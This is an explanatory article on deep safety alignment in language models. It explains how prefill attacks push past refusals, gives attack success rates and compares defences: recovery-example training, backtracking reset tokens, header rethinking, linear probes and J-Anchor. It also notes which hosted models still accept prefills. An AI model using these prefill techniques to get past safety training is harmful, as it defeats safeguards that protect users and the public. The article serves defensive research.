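# Deep safety alignment: how well it withstands adaptive attacks and what it costs in helpfulness

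## How is a model trained to recover from a harmful answer?

Ordinary safety training teaches large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests at the outset. Deep safety alignment also teaches them to stop and refuse when they have already begun a harmful answer. Researchers turned to it in 2024, after finding that models that almost always refused from the first word would often finish a harmful answer once something had got them past that word.

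A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and whatever text the answer already contains. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

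$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

In normal operation, the model cannot delete a token after generating it. It also predicts the next token the same way regardless of who wrote the earlier ones, so if a person supplies the first ten words of the answer, the model continues as if it had written them itself. Text supplied this way is called a prefill.

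Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts plausible text and will often answer a harmful request like any other. Developers then train the base model to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it model answers to imitate. In preference training, they show it, or a reward system, which of several answers is better. Both methods include harmful requests for which the right answer is a refusal. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of training only makes harmful output less likely and leaves the ability to produce it in place. The paper argues by analogy, extending findings about reasoning training to safety, but its view is consistent with what follows.

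### Why the first few words decide so much

Much of the evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave two small open chat models the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

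To test whether these uniform openings affect the rest of the response or are only a matter of style, the team prefilled refusal openings in the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. Without a prefilled opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. That fell to 16.4% with "I cannot" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same three figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. Each model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were the same in all three conditions. In ordinary writing, a text that begins by declining seldom goes on to comply, and base models have already learned that pattern.

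Safety training can therefore succeed easily by making the model very likely to open with a refusal, while leaving its behaviour after that opening mostly unchanged. Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer.

To check whether real chat models had taken the cheap way, they compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, along harmful answers. They first collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that fine-tuning had stripped of its safety behaviour. At each position $k$ they gave both models the same request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the chat model's probabilities, $Q$ for the base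 model's and $v$ running over the vocabulary, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as the chat model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For both model families, it was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model was predicting much the same continuation as the base model, which had no safety training.

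An extreme case shows why this is a problem. Call the harmful answer $h$, its first token $h_1$ and the remainder $h_{>1}$. Suppose safety training sets $\pi(h_1 \mid x) = 0$ and leaves $\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 1$. The probability of the whole harmful answer is then $0 \times 1 = 0$, so a tester who sends requests and reads the replies will never see it. But if someone prefills $h_1$, the model no longer has to choose that token, and it writes the rest with certainty. Zero is an idealisation. If the first token had a probability of one in a thousand, the model would produce the harmful answer about once in a thousand tries without a prefill.

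Real chat models were less extreme but failed in the same way. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests for which an attack yields an answer judged harmful) rose from near zero to over half. They trace several other weaknesses to the same source. For example, optimized suffixes are strings that an automated search adds to a request to make the model comply. The search commonly optimizes only for an agreeable opening, which is enough if the model's safety is all in the opening.

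Safety training stops at the opening of an answer, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't naturally write half a set of burglary instructions and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward depends on answers that the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening and so is rarely penalized for how it continues one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on learning dynamics, in which each token's tendency to fit the ones before it concentrates the training updates near the start of the answer.

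In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from safe ones using a model's internal activations just before the answer began. After the researchers forced an agreeable opening, the classifier's accuracy quickly fell to slightly above chance and stayed there. The signal it relied on therefore fades when the model would need it to recover. This does not prove that the model has lost the information about what the user asked for, because that information may have moved elsewhere in the network, where a classifier fitted at one position can miss it.

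### What the divergence can and cannot show

KL divergence measures how much two models' token predictions differ, but not which model is safer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this when they call it a "neutral measure". If training had made a model more harmful deep in its answers, the divergence there would also be high. KL divergence can therefore show where training has changed a model, but establishing that the change is towards safety requires attacking the model and judging its outputs.

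*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures whether training makes the tokens of an unsafe answer more or less likely. At each position in the answer, it takes the untrained model's log probability for the actual next token and subtracts the trained model's. A positive number means that training made the token less likely. Over positions 20 to 100, ordinary preference training scored 3.3 on average across three models, and a staged version scored 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. The models with higher scores also withstood prefills better. But even this measure tracks only one particular unsafe text, and a model could avoid that text by writing a different unsafe one.

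The models in Qi and colleagues' study are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so it is harder to say whether the largest current systems are shallow in the same sense. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but relies on Qi and colleagues' work for that claim. Its own model differs because it writes an assessment of the request before committing to answer or refuse. The divergence that training causes is spread over this assessment, peaks around the token that records the decision, and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, depending on the change, so safety still depends a good deal on one place in the text, though no longer on the first word. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) repeats the measurement on a model that reasons before it answers. It reports high divergence throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data, and very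 little on general data. Shallowness therefore depends on how developers train a model.

### Recovery examples

Training data don't otherwise contain refusals in the middle of harmful answers, so Qi and colleagues constructed some, which they call safety recovery examples. Each starts from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text consists of the request, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal, with no transition between them. After a request for a burglary plan, for example, the answer might break off mid-sentence in step one and continue with "I cannot fulfill your request." Neither human writers nor the model itself would have produced such text, because it is incoherent.

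The aim is to keep the probability of the remaining harmful text low at every depth $k$, depth being the number of answer tokens already written when the model has to recover. Safety training that achieves this is deep safety alignment. The training minimises the following quantity over the weights $\theta$:

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

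The first term concerns safety and is computed over $D_H$, a set of 256 triplets. Minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$ makes the refusal $r$ more likely after the first $k$ harmful tokens. Those tokens appear only as context, to the right of the bar, so the training does not teach the model to write them.

The depth $k$ is drawn from the distribution $P_k$. In half the cases, $k$ is 0 and the example is an ordinary refusal. In the other half, $k$ is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The ordinary refusals matter because a model trained only on late recoveries would get no practice in declining at the start, which is still the best place to decline.

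The second term protects the model's usefulness by training it to keep its old behaviour on harmless requests. $D_B$ contains ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and the target answers $y'$ are the ones the model gave before the new training began. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones.

The requests in $D_H$ came mostly from an existing collection of adversarial tests, and the team checked that none of them appeared in the benchmarks used later. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy of that model with its safety training removed generated the harmful answers. Training made ten passes over the 256 triplets in batches of 16, for a total of roughly 160 updates. This is very little training by the standards of the field.

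After fine-tuning on recovery examples, the model's divergence from the base model was much higher at the later positions of harmful answers. Attack tests showed that this change made the model safer. With prefills of 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from between 42% and 57% to below 5%, while scores on tests of usefulness changed little. Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's original training data, so they could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model, which they describe as "inherently sub-optimal". Their experiment doesn't show how much deeper the effect would go if recovery examples were part of safety training from the beginning.

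### Backtracking

A model trained on recovery examples stops partway through a harmful answer, but the harmful words before the refusal remain. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) proposed removing them by adding a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model emits this token, the system that delivers the answer discards the token and everything before it, so the user receives only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it identify what went wrong. The design assumes a single reset per answer.

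Training uses a request $x$ with a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. Safety datasets often contain such pairs, since people build them by sampling several answers and labelling them. The first problem is where to cut the unsafe answer. A fragment cut too early may contain nothing unsafe, which would teach the model to reset unnecessarily, while one cut too late would teach it to waste tokens on harmful text before resetting. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe answer at random points until they got a fragment that a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, judged unsafe, and used that one.

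Supervised training then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{reset} \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus \text{prefix}(y^-))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The first term makes a reset followed by the safe answer likely after an unsafe fragment. The second is ordinary training on the safe answer. As in Qi and colleagues' objective, the unsafe fragment is only context.

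The model is then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Zhang and colleagues built some pairs that favour resetting and others that discourage it. In their example, a user asks where to hide drugs at work. In the pair that favours a reset, the better answer starts to suggest a hiding place, then resets and declines, while the worse answer completes the suggestion. In the pair that discourages a reset, the better answer declines without resetting, while the worse one starts to decline, then resets and names a hiding place.

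The two answers in each pair share their opening words. DPO works on the difference between the answers' log-probabilities, so the shared words cancel and the model learns whether to reset or carry on at the point where the answers diverge. In every negative pair, the reset leads to an unsafe answer, so no pair trains the model not to abandon a safe answer for another safe one. Zhang and colleagues mention that such pairs are possible but did not try them, and their trained models discarded some safe answers.

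Training started from the base models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, because the chat versions had already undergone safety training of unknown content. The data contained 12,260 pairs of general conversation and 1,367 safety pairs. An earlier equal mix of the two had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. Llama Guard 2 judged the trained models' answers to 1,033 harmful requests from four public sets, with no attack applied.

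| Training | Gemma-2-2B, unsafe answers | Gemma-2-2B, resets | Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers | Llama-3-8B, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary | 10.6% | – | 5.3% | – |
| Supervised, with backtracking | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Supervised and preference, ordinary | 10.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
| Supervised and preference, with backtracking | 6.1% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

In the like-for-like comparison for Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5%, or from about 54 answers to about 15. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 6.1%, which does not match any Llama figure in its results.) Supervised training alone achieved little because the models almost never used the new token until the preference pairs taught them to. The gain was smaller on Gemma, and unsafe answers rose from 5 to 8 on one of the four sets, which had 100 requests.

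One weakness of the experiment is that Llama Guard 2 filtered the safety data, chose the unsafe fragments and graded the results. A model could have learned to avoid only what this classifier flags, and the grading would miss any other harmful answers. The baseline models trained on the same filtered data, which partly addresses this concern, but the choice of fragments affected only the backtracking models.

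### Later versions

Both methods train on harmful text from another source, which may differ from the mistakes the model would make itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) trains on the model's own errors. A critic comments on the model's live output, and the model learns to give a signal that deletes a stated number of tokens, then to continue from there. This lets it keep the sound part of an answer, whereas the reset token deletes the whole answer.

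*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer. The paper first shows that these models have the same weakness in their reasoning, before the answer begins. When four models had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, their average share of safe answers on a set of harmful requests fell from about 58% to 37%. Some of the effect may occur simply because the reasoning came from another model, because a fifth model, Qwen3-4B, became less safe even when it continued from the reasoning of the safest of the other models.

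The training method RECAP starts the model's response to some harmful requests with unsafe reasoning, and to some harmless requests with reasoning that leans towards refusal. The model is rewarded only for its final answer, and the training updates count only the tokens after the supplied reasoning. It has no scripted refusal to copy, so it must learn how to recover by itself. It practises recovering from both harmful compliance and needless refusal, which neither of the 2024 methods attempted.

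### What an attacker can reach

Attack success rates depend on how a study grades the answers. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only 5s as successful attacks, so an answer with some harmful content could count as a failed attack. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe. A 5% rate in one study therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 5% rate in the other, and it is safest to compare models within the same study.

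The rates also depend on how much of the exchange the attacker controls. An attacker with only prompt access, like anyone using a chatbot, writes the request, and the model writes the whole answer. An attacker with prefill access also writes the start of the answer. Some companies have promoted prefilling as a convenience. For example, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for skipping preambles and enforcing formats. Anthropic has since withdrawn it from its newer models. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a prefill, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno. Attackers therefore can't prefill those models directly, but an attacker with prompt access can still try to make the model write an agreeable opening itself.

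An attacker with the weights can prefill the model's answers at will, compute optimized suffixes against it, or fine-tune away its safety behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the weights and the defence but has to get the harmful answer from a hosted copy, and can't put the reset token into a request or change its probability. This case is realistic because some companies publish a model's weights and presumably run a version of it in their own products.

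An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Attacks that predate a defence can fail because they were aimed at something else, so security researchers give little credit to a defence that has faced only those. Qi and colleagues concede that their recovery training may not withstand future adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against their own method, which searches for a request that draws out the harmful answer and prevents the reset.

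## How deep into an answer does recovery work?

Prefilling is the most direct test of recovery because the tester can set the depth by starting the model's answer with, say, 5, 40 or 500 tokens of harmful text.

Recovery works well at the depths that the training covered. When Qi and colleagues added recovery examples with harmful prefixes of up to 100 tokens, attack success at 40 prefilled tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. A version of Llama-2 wrote the harmful text for training and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote it for the test, so the model can't have succeeded just by recognising the style of the training text. They also left the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) empty, because prefilling generally succeeds more often that way.

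Backtracking did well too. Zhang, Chi and colleagues report that prefilling succeeded on 85.0% of requests against an ordinary Llama-3-8B and on 2.6% against the backtracking version, which reset in 98.9% of its answers. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, success fell from 50.4% to 11.6%, with resets in 92.7% of answers. Even if all 7.3% of Gemma's answers without a reset were harmful, at least another 4.3% were harmful despite a reset, so the second attempt was not always safe. The prefills appear to have been short, agreeable openings, so the results show only that backtracking works near the start of an answer.

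### Past the trained depth

To test how much the length of the training prefixes matters, Qi and colleagues repeated their training with harmful prefixes of at most 5, 25 or 50 tokens instead of 100. They then prefilled up to 160 tokens, more than any of these models had seen in training. The table gives attack success rates. The last column gives a rough measure of helpfulness, which is how often a judge preferred the model's answers over an older OpenAI model's on ordinary instructions.

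| Longest training prefix | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 50.1% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5% |

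Training on very short prefixes helped very little. The model trained on prefixes of at most 5 harmful tokens could recover after 5, but by 40 tokens it had lost most of the benefit. The model trained on prefixes of up to 100 tokens still recovered after 160 in most cases.

In the middle rows, attack success rises once the prefill is longer than the training prefixes, then flattens. For the model trained on prefixes of up to 25 tokens, it rose from 15.2% at 40 tokens to 22.7% at 160. The 160-token prefill is more than six times as long as the longest prefix used in training, yet the attack success rate is less than half the rate without recovery training.

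The number of recovery examples matters as well as their depth. In a second set of runs, the team kept the maximum prefix at 100 tokens and varied the share of safety examples that had a harmful prefix. When the share was a quarter instead of half, attack success at 160 tokens was 14.8%, the same as when the maximum prefix was halved. When every safety example had a harmful prefix, it was 5.2%. The standard run had about 1,280 recovery examples, counting repeats, or roughly 13 for each depth from 1 to 100, which left plenty of room to add more.

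### The 500-token test

Real harmful answers can be much longer than 160 tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed backtracking, tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. They took harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens from a deliberately misaligned GPT model and used the first part of each as the prefill.

At 500 tokens into an answer, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks, while a version trained on recovery examples refused between 47.0% and 61.3%. That version refused about 90% at 100 tokens, the greatest depth covered in its training.

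Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, refused under 25% of requests on one benchmark after a prefill of only 100 tokens. With longer prefills, its refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15%. Prefills of 100 to 200 tokens with only generic content could be enough, so an attacker did not need to have the harmful answer already. These results show that a strong commercial model was vulnerable to prefilling. The paper describes Claude Sonnet 4 as deeply aligned but gives no details of its training, so the results are weak evidence about recovery examples in particular.

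Subtracting these refusal rates from 100 does not make them comparable with Qi and colleagues' attack success rates. Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge read the whole answer, whereas Zhang, Estornell and colleagues searched only the next 50 tokens for phrases typical of a refusal. If a model drifts into vague or harmless text, the GPT-4 judge would count that as safe and the keyword search as a failure to refuse. The keyword search also misses a refusal that comes after 60 tokens, and it counts an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then carries on with the harmful content.

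The difference can be large, judging by the untrained models. At 160 tokens, GPT-4 gave the worst score to fewer than half of the original Llama-2's answers, while at 500 tokens the keyword search found almost no refusals from the ordinary Gemma-2. Part of that gap must come from the different models and depths. The drop from about 90% to roughly 55% in the recovery-trained Gemma-2 is easier to interpret because the model and the measure stayed the same.

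### Does deeper training only move the failure point?

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that deep alignment "merely pushes the failure point deeper". If a developer trains a model to recover up to 100 tokens into an answer, an attacker can prefill more than that. They attribute this to a conflict in the training, since the model learns to continue smoothly from ordinary instruction data and to break off from recovery examples. At depths the recovery examples don't reach, it continues smoothly.

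Taken literally, this predicts that a recovery-trained model will behave like an untrained one once the prefill is longer than its training prefixes. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to 5 tokens comes close, with 40.0% attack success at 160 tokens against 47.9% for the untrained model, but the other three models do not. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' own results also contradict this prediction, since their recovery-trained Gemma-2 still refused about half of the requests at five times its trained depth, while the untrained model refused almost none.

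The results do support the weaker claim that recovery fades with depth and that deeper training slows the fading. This may not help much if a developer's users can prefill whatever they like, because a model that refuses half the time may well comply on the second or third try. The training prefixes in both papers were at most 100 tokens long, so it is unclear whether training on prefixes of 1,000 tokens would keep the refusal rate near 90% at 5,000.

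Models that haven't been trained on prefills can fail at much shallower depths. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a defence against attacks that work through the prompt, and also tests it on prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Average attack success across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but for Llama3-8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. The paper acknowledges that some models may still need training aimed at prefills.

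### Checking again at the assistant header

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose checking the model's answer at intervals, without changing the model itself. Chat software marks the start of each turn with a few special tokens, and those that open the model's turn are called the assistant header. In ordinary safety training, refusals repeatedly come straight after this header, so the team reasoned that the model's judgement about whether to refuse had become tied to it. When they inserted the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, models often stopped and refused.

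They built two defences on this. The first, which they call rethinking, needs no training. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens in it. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise it throws the copy away and the model continues the original answer.

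After 500 harmful tokens, rethinking raised the refusal rate of the ordinary Gemma-2-9B from at most 1.3% to between 79.2% and 93.6%. It also brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95% on the benchmark where that rate had fallen sharply. Rethinking depends on how well the original safety training worked, and it did worse on less aligned models such as a DeepSeek reasoning model.

In the Claude test, the team had no access to the model's special tokens, so they imitated the header by adding a second assistant message that contained only the word "assistant". According to Anthropic's current documentation, the system merges consecutive messages from the same side into one turn. If it also did so in 2025, Claude received only a stray word in the middle of its answer, and something other than the header may have prompted it to stop.

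The second defence reads the model's internal state at the inserted header without generating any text. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of those numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With $h$ for the hidden state, and with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that the probe learns from examples, it estimates

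$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The software stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful. The team trained one probe per model on about 600,000 hidden states, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless answers of up to 500 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe flagged 99.7% to 100% of the 500-token prefills, and the share flagged stayed close to 100% for all the open models at depths up to 2,500 tokens. Each check took about 25 milliseconds because the model had already stored its computations for the earlier text.

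The inserted header was a much better place to probe than the answer itself. Probes trained on the answer's most recent token were consistently less accurate, and in Llama-3.1-8B the harmful and harmless cases became harder to separate at that token as the answer grew, but easier to separate at the header. This helps explain why, in *From Shallow to Deep*, a classifier's accuracy fell to slightly above chance after a forced agreeable opening. The model probably still had the information, which a probe can recover from a better position.

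Other work on the internals of prefilled models supports this. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that models represented harmful requests as harmful just as strongly when a prefill made them comply as when they refused. Strengthening that signal in the first half of the response restored some refusals, while strengthening it in the second half had almost no effect. Blocking the early response from attending to the prefill raised refusals by 21 percentage points. A base model with no safety training depended on the prefill in the same way. A prefill therefore seems to work through the ordinary tendency of language models to continue the text in front of them, rather than by actively switching safety off.

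*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracks two internal signals along the prefill, one associated with words such as "harmful" and the other with words such as "cannot". Both weakened as the prefill grew. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level normal for harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still above it. The paper's defence measures both signals at the header, before the prefill starts, and sets a target for the refusal signal in proportion to the stronger of the two. Whenever the refusal signal falls below that target, the defence adds the difference to the hidden state. It does not intervene if neither signal was high at the start. The paper reports large reductions in attack success on open models from several families, for both short prefilled openings and longer prefills that contain several sentences or part of an answer.

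The near-perfect figures for the probe call for caution because it may have learned partly to recognise one model's writing. The harmful answers used to train it and the prefills used to test it all came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless training answers came from other sources. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also caught most of the harmful answers that the tested models wrote themselves under other attacks.

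Two alternatives to the header also caught nearly all of the same 500-token prefills. Simply asking Gemma-2 whether its previous response was harmful caught 95.0% to 99.2%, which is better than rethinking, and Granite Guardian, a separate safety classifier from IBM, caught 95.6% to 99.6%. The probe's main advantages over these were speed and, according to the paper, fewer false alarms. Simply asking the model also failed on reasoning models. With all of these methods, harmful text can reach the user between checkpoints, and the checks work only if the person running the model chooses to use them. The probe did remain effective after further fine-tuning of the model.

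### Retraining the late positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, return to the weights and try to finish what safety training left undone. They argue that training updates are strongest for the first tokens of an answer and weaken further along, so that the model keeps the habits of its base version at later positions. To find those habits, they compare the two versions at each position $t$ and collect what they call base-favoured tokens:

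$$B_t = \{\,v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\}$$

These are the tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. The team first tried suppressing them while the model was writing. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 4 tokens prefilled, this cut attack success from 47.5% to 0.2%. But it required running both models at every step, so the team looked for a way to build the change into the model through training.

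The training uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position in a harmful answer, it picks the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed those in the aligned model, and penalises the model in training for giving them large logits. At the same time, that model learns to imitate a teacher, whose logits are

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

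The teacher therefore lies slightly beyond the aligned model, in the direction away from the base model. The training data were 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, plus 5,000 school math problems to preserve general ability. Human graders then scored the answers to 384 different harmful requests, each with a prefilled opening, and counted only the answers with the worst score.

| Model | Attack success before | After |
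|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |

The improvement is large but uneven, and prefilling still worked on nearly half of the requests to Qwen-2.5. The conference version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, claims reductions of 96–98% across model families, but only Llama-2 achieved that among these four. Bach and colleagues also tested recovery examples on Llama-2, and the attack success rate was 0.8%. With 384 requests, that is three harmful answers, one more than at 0.5%.

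The experiment also provides little evidence about depth, although depth is the paper's subject. The prefills were the benchmark's short target phrases, and the plots of how models change along an answer stop at about 20 tokens. A method that repairs late positions should show its advantage at 500 tokens, where recovery examples are known to become less effective, but the paper doesn't test that far into an answer.

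The diagnosis is less convincing than the results. Each model's probabilities must add up to one, so any two models that differ will have some base-favoured tokens. Their presence therefore doesn't show that training was incomplete. Most of those the team found were punctuation and formatting. Base-favoured tokens were also more common at the start of harmful answers, where safety training has its strongest effect, than later on. Bach and colleagues attribute the early ones to competition between old and new habits and the late ones to weak training, but the count alone can't distinguish between these causes.

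Qi and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against the idea that late positions are difficult to train. Their recovery examples placed the refusal up to 100 tokens into the answer, and the model learned from them in about 160 updates. Weak updates may contribute to shallow alignment, but the lack of recovery examples in ordinary training data seems to be the bigger cause.

### Who can prefill?

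Anyone who runs a model from published weights can prefill its answers, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every recent open-weight model it tested was vulnerable. Whoever runs the model can also switch off header checks and J-Anchor, which are part of the software around it. Recovery training is harder to remove because it changes the weights.

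Developers who use a hosted model can prefill only if the provider allows it, and providers change their rules. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the current API reference page, still describes prefilling but warns that models without support for it will return an error. Agno puts the cut-off at Claude 4.6. Anthropic's list of models also includes Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It gives retirement dates of 30 November 2026 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Opus 4.5, so developers can presumably still prefill Haiku 4.5 and, until January, Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4, which did so badly in the 100-token test, is no longer listed.

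The newer models allow prefilling in only one case. If a Claude model refuses partway through an answer, the developer can send the request and the text written so far to another model, along with a code issued with the refusal. The code permits only that prefill and expires after five minutes. The prefilled text must be what the first model wrote, so a developer can't use the exception to insert a harmful opening of their own.

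## Can harmful text in the middle of a refusal still take over?

A prefill puts harmful text at the start of an answer, but it can also appear after the model has begun to refuse. Lyu, Jia and colleagues tested this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Standard chat models usually carried on with the harmful answer, and the refusal before it made almost no difference.

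The paper attributes this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. This tendency is normally useful because it keeps an essay on topic, but it applies equally to harmful text. Lyu and colleagues argue that it also explains why ordinary safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer.

### Why late tokens teach the model so little

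A base model can already continue a refusal if given the opening. Training it on full refusals therefore mostly teaches it to produce the first few tokens, since it could already predict the rest.

To make this exact, Lyu and colleagues assume that the base model becomes almost certain of each token once an answer is under way. For any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

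$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

They assume this for both refusals and harmful answers. The next step concerns the softmax function, which turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. When a logit changes slightly, the probabilities change at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \pi_i(1-\pi_i) & \text{if } i = j \\ -\pi_i \pi_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

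If one token has a probability near 1, all the others are near 0, and every one of these rates is close to zero. For a token at 0.99, the rate for its own logit is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a token at 0.5. Let $A$ be the matrix of all these rates, and let $\lVert A \rVert_F$ be its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then

$$\lVert A \rVert_F^2 \;\le\; 1 - \sum_i \pi_i^2 \;\le\; 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 \;<\; 2\varepsilon$$

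Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, which in turn change the logits. If the logits can respond to the weights at a rate of at most $C$, the chain rule gives

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \rVert_F < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about $0.14\,C$. Late tokens therefore contribute little to each update, and updates from early tokens barely affect late predictions. This also holds within harmful answers, so the trained model continues them much as the base model would. The proof extends to many updates, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, provided the total change in the weights is small.

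The theorem's weak point is its assumption, which Lyu and colleagues checked on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, well short of 1. At 0.5, $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ equals 1 and the bound is $C$, which holds for any set of probabilities, so the theorem puts no special limit on late tokens.

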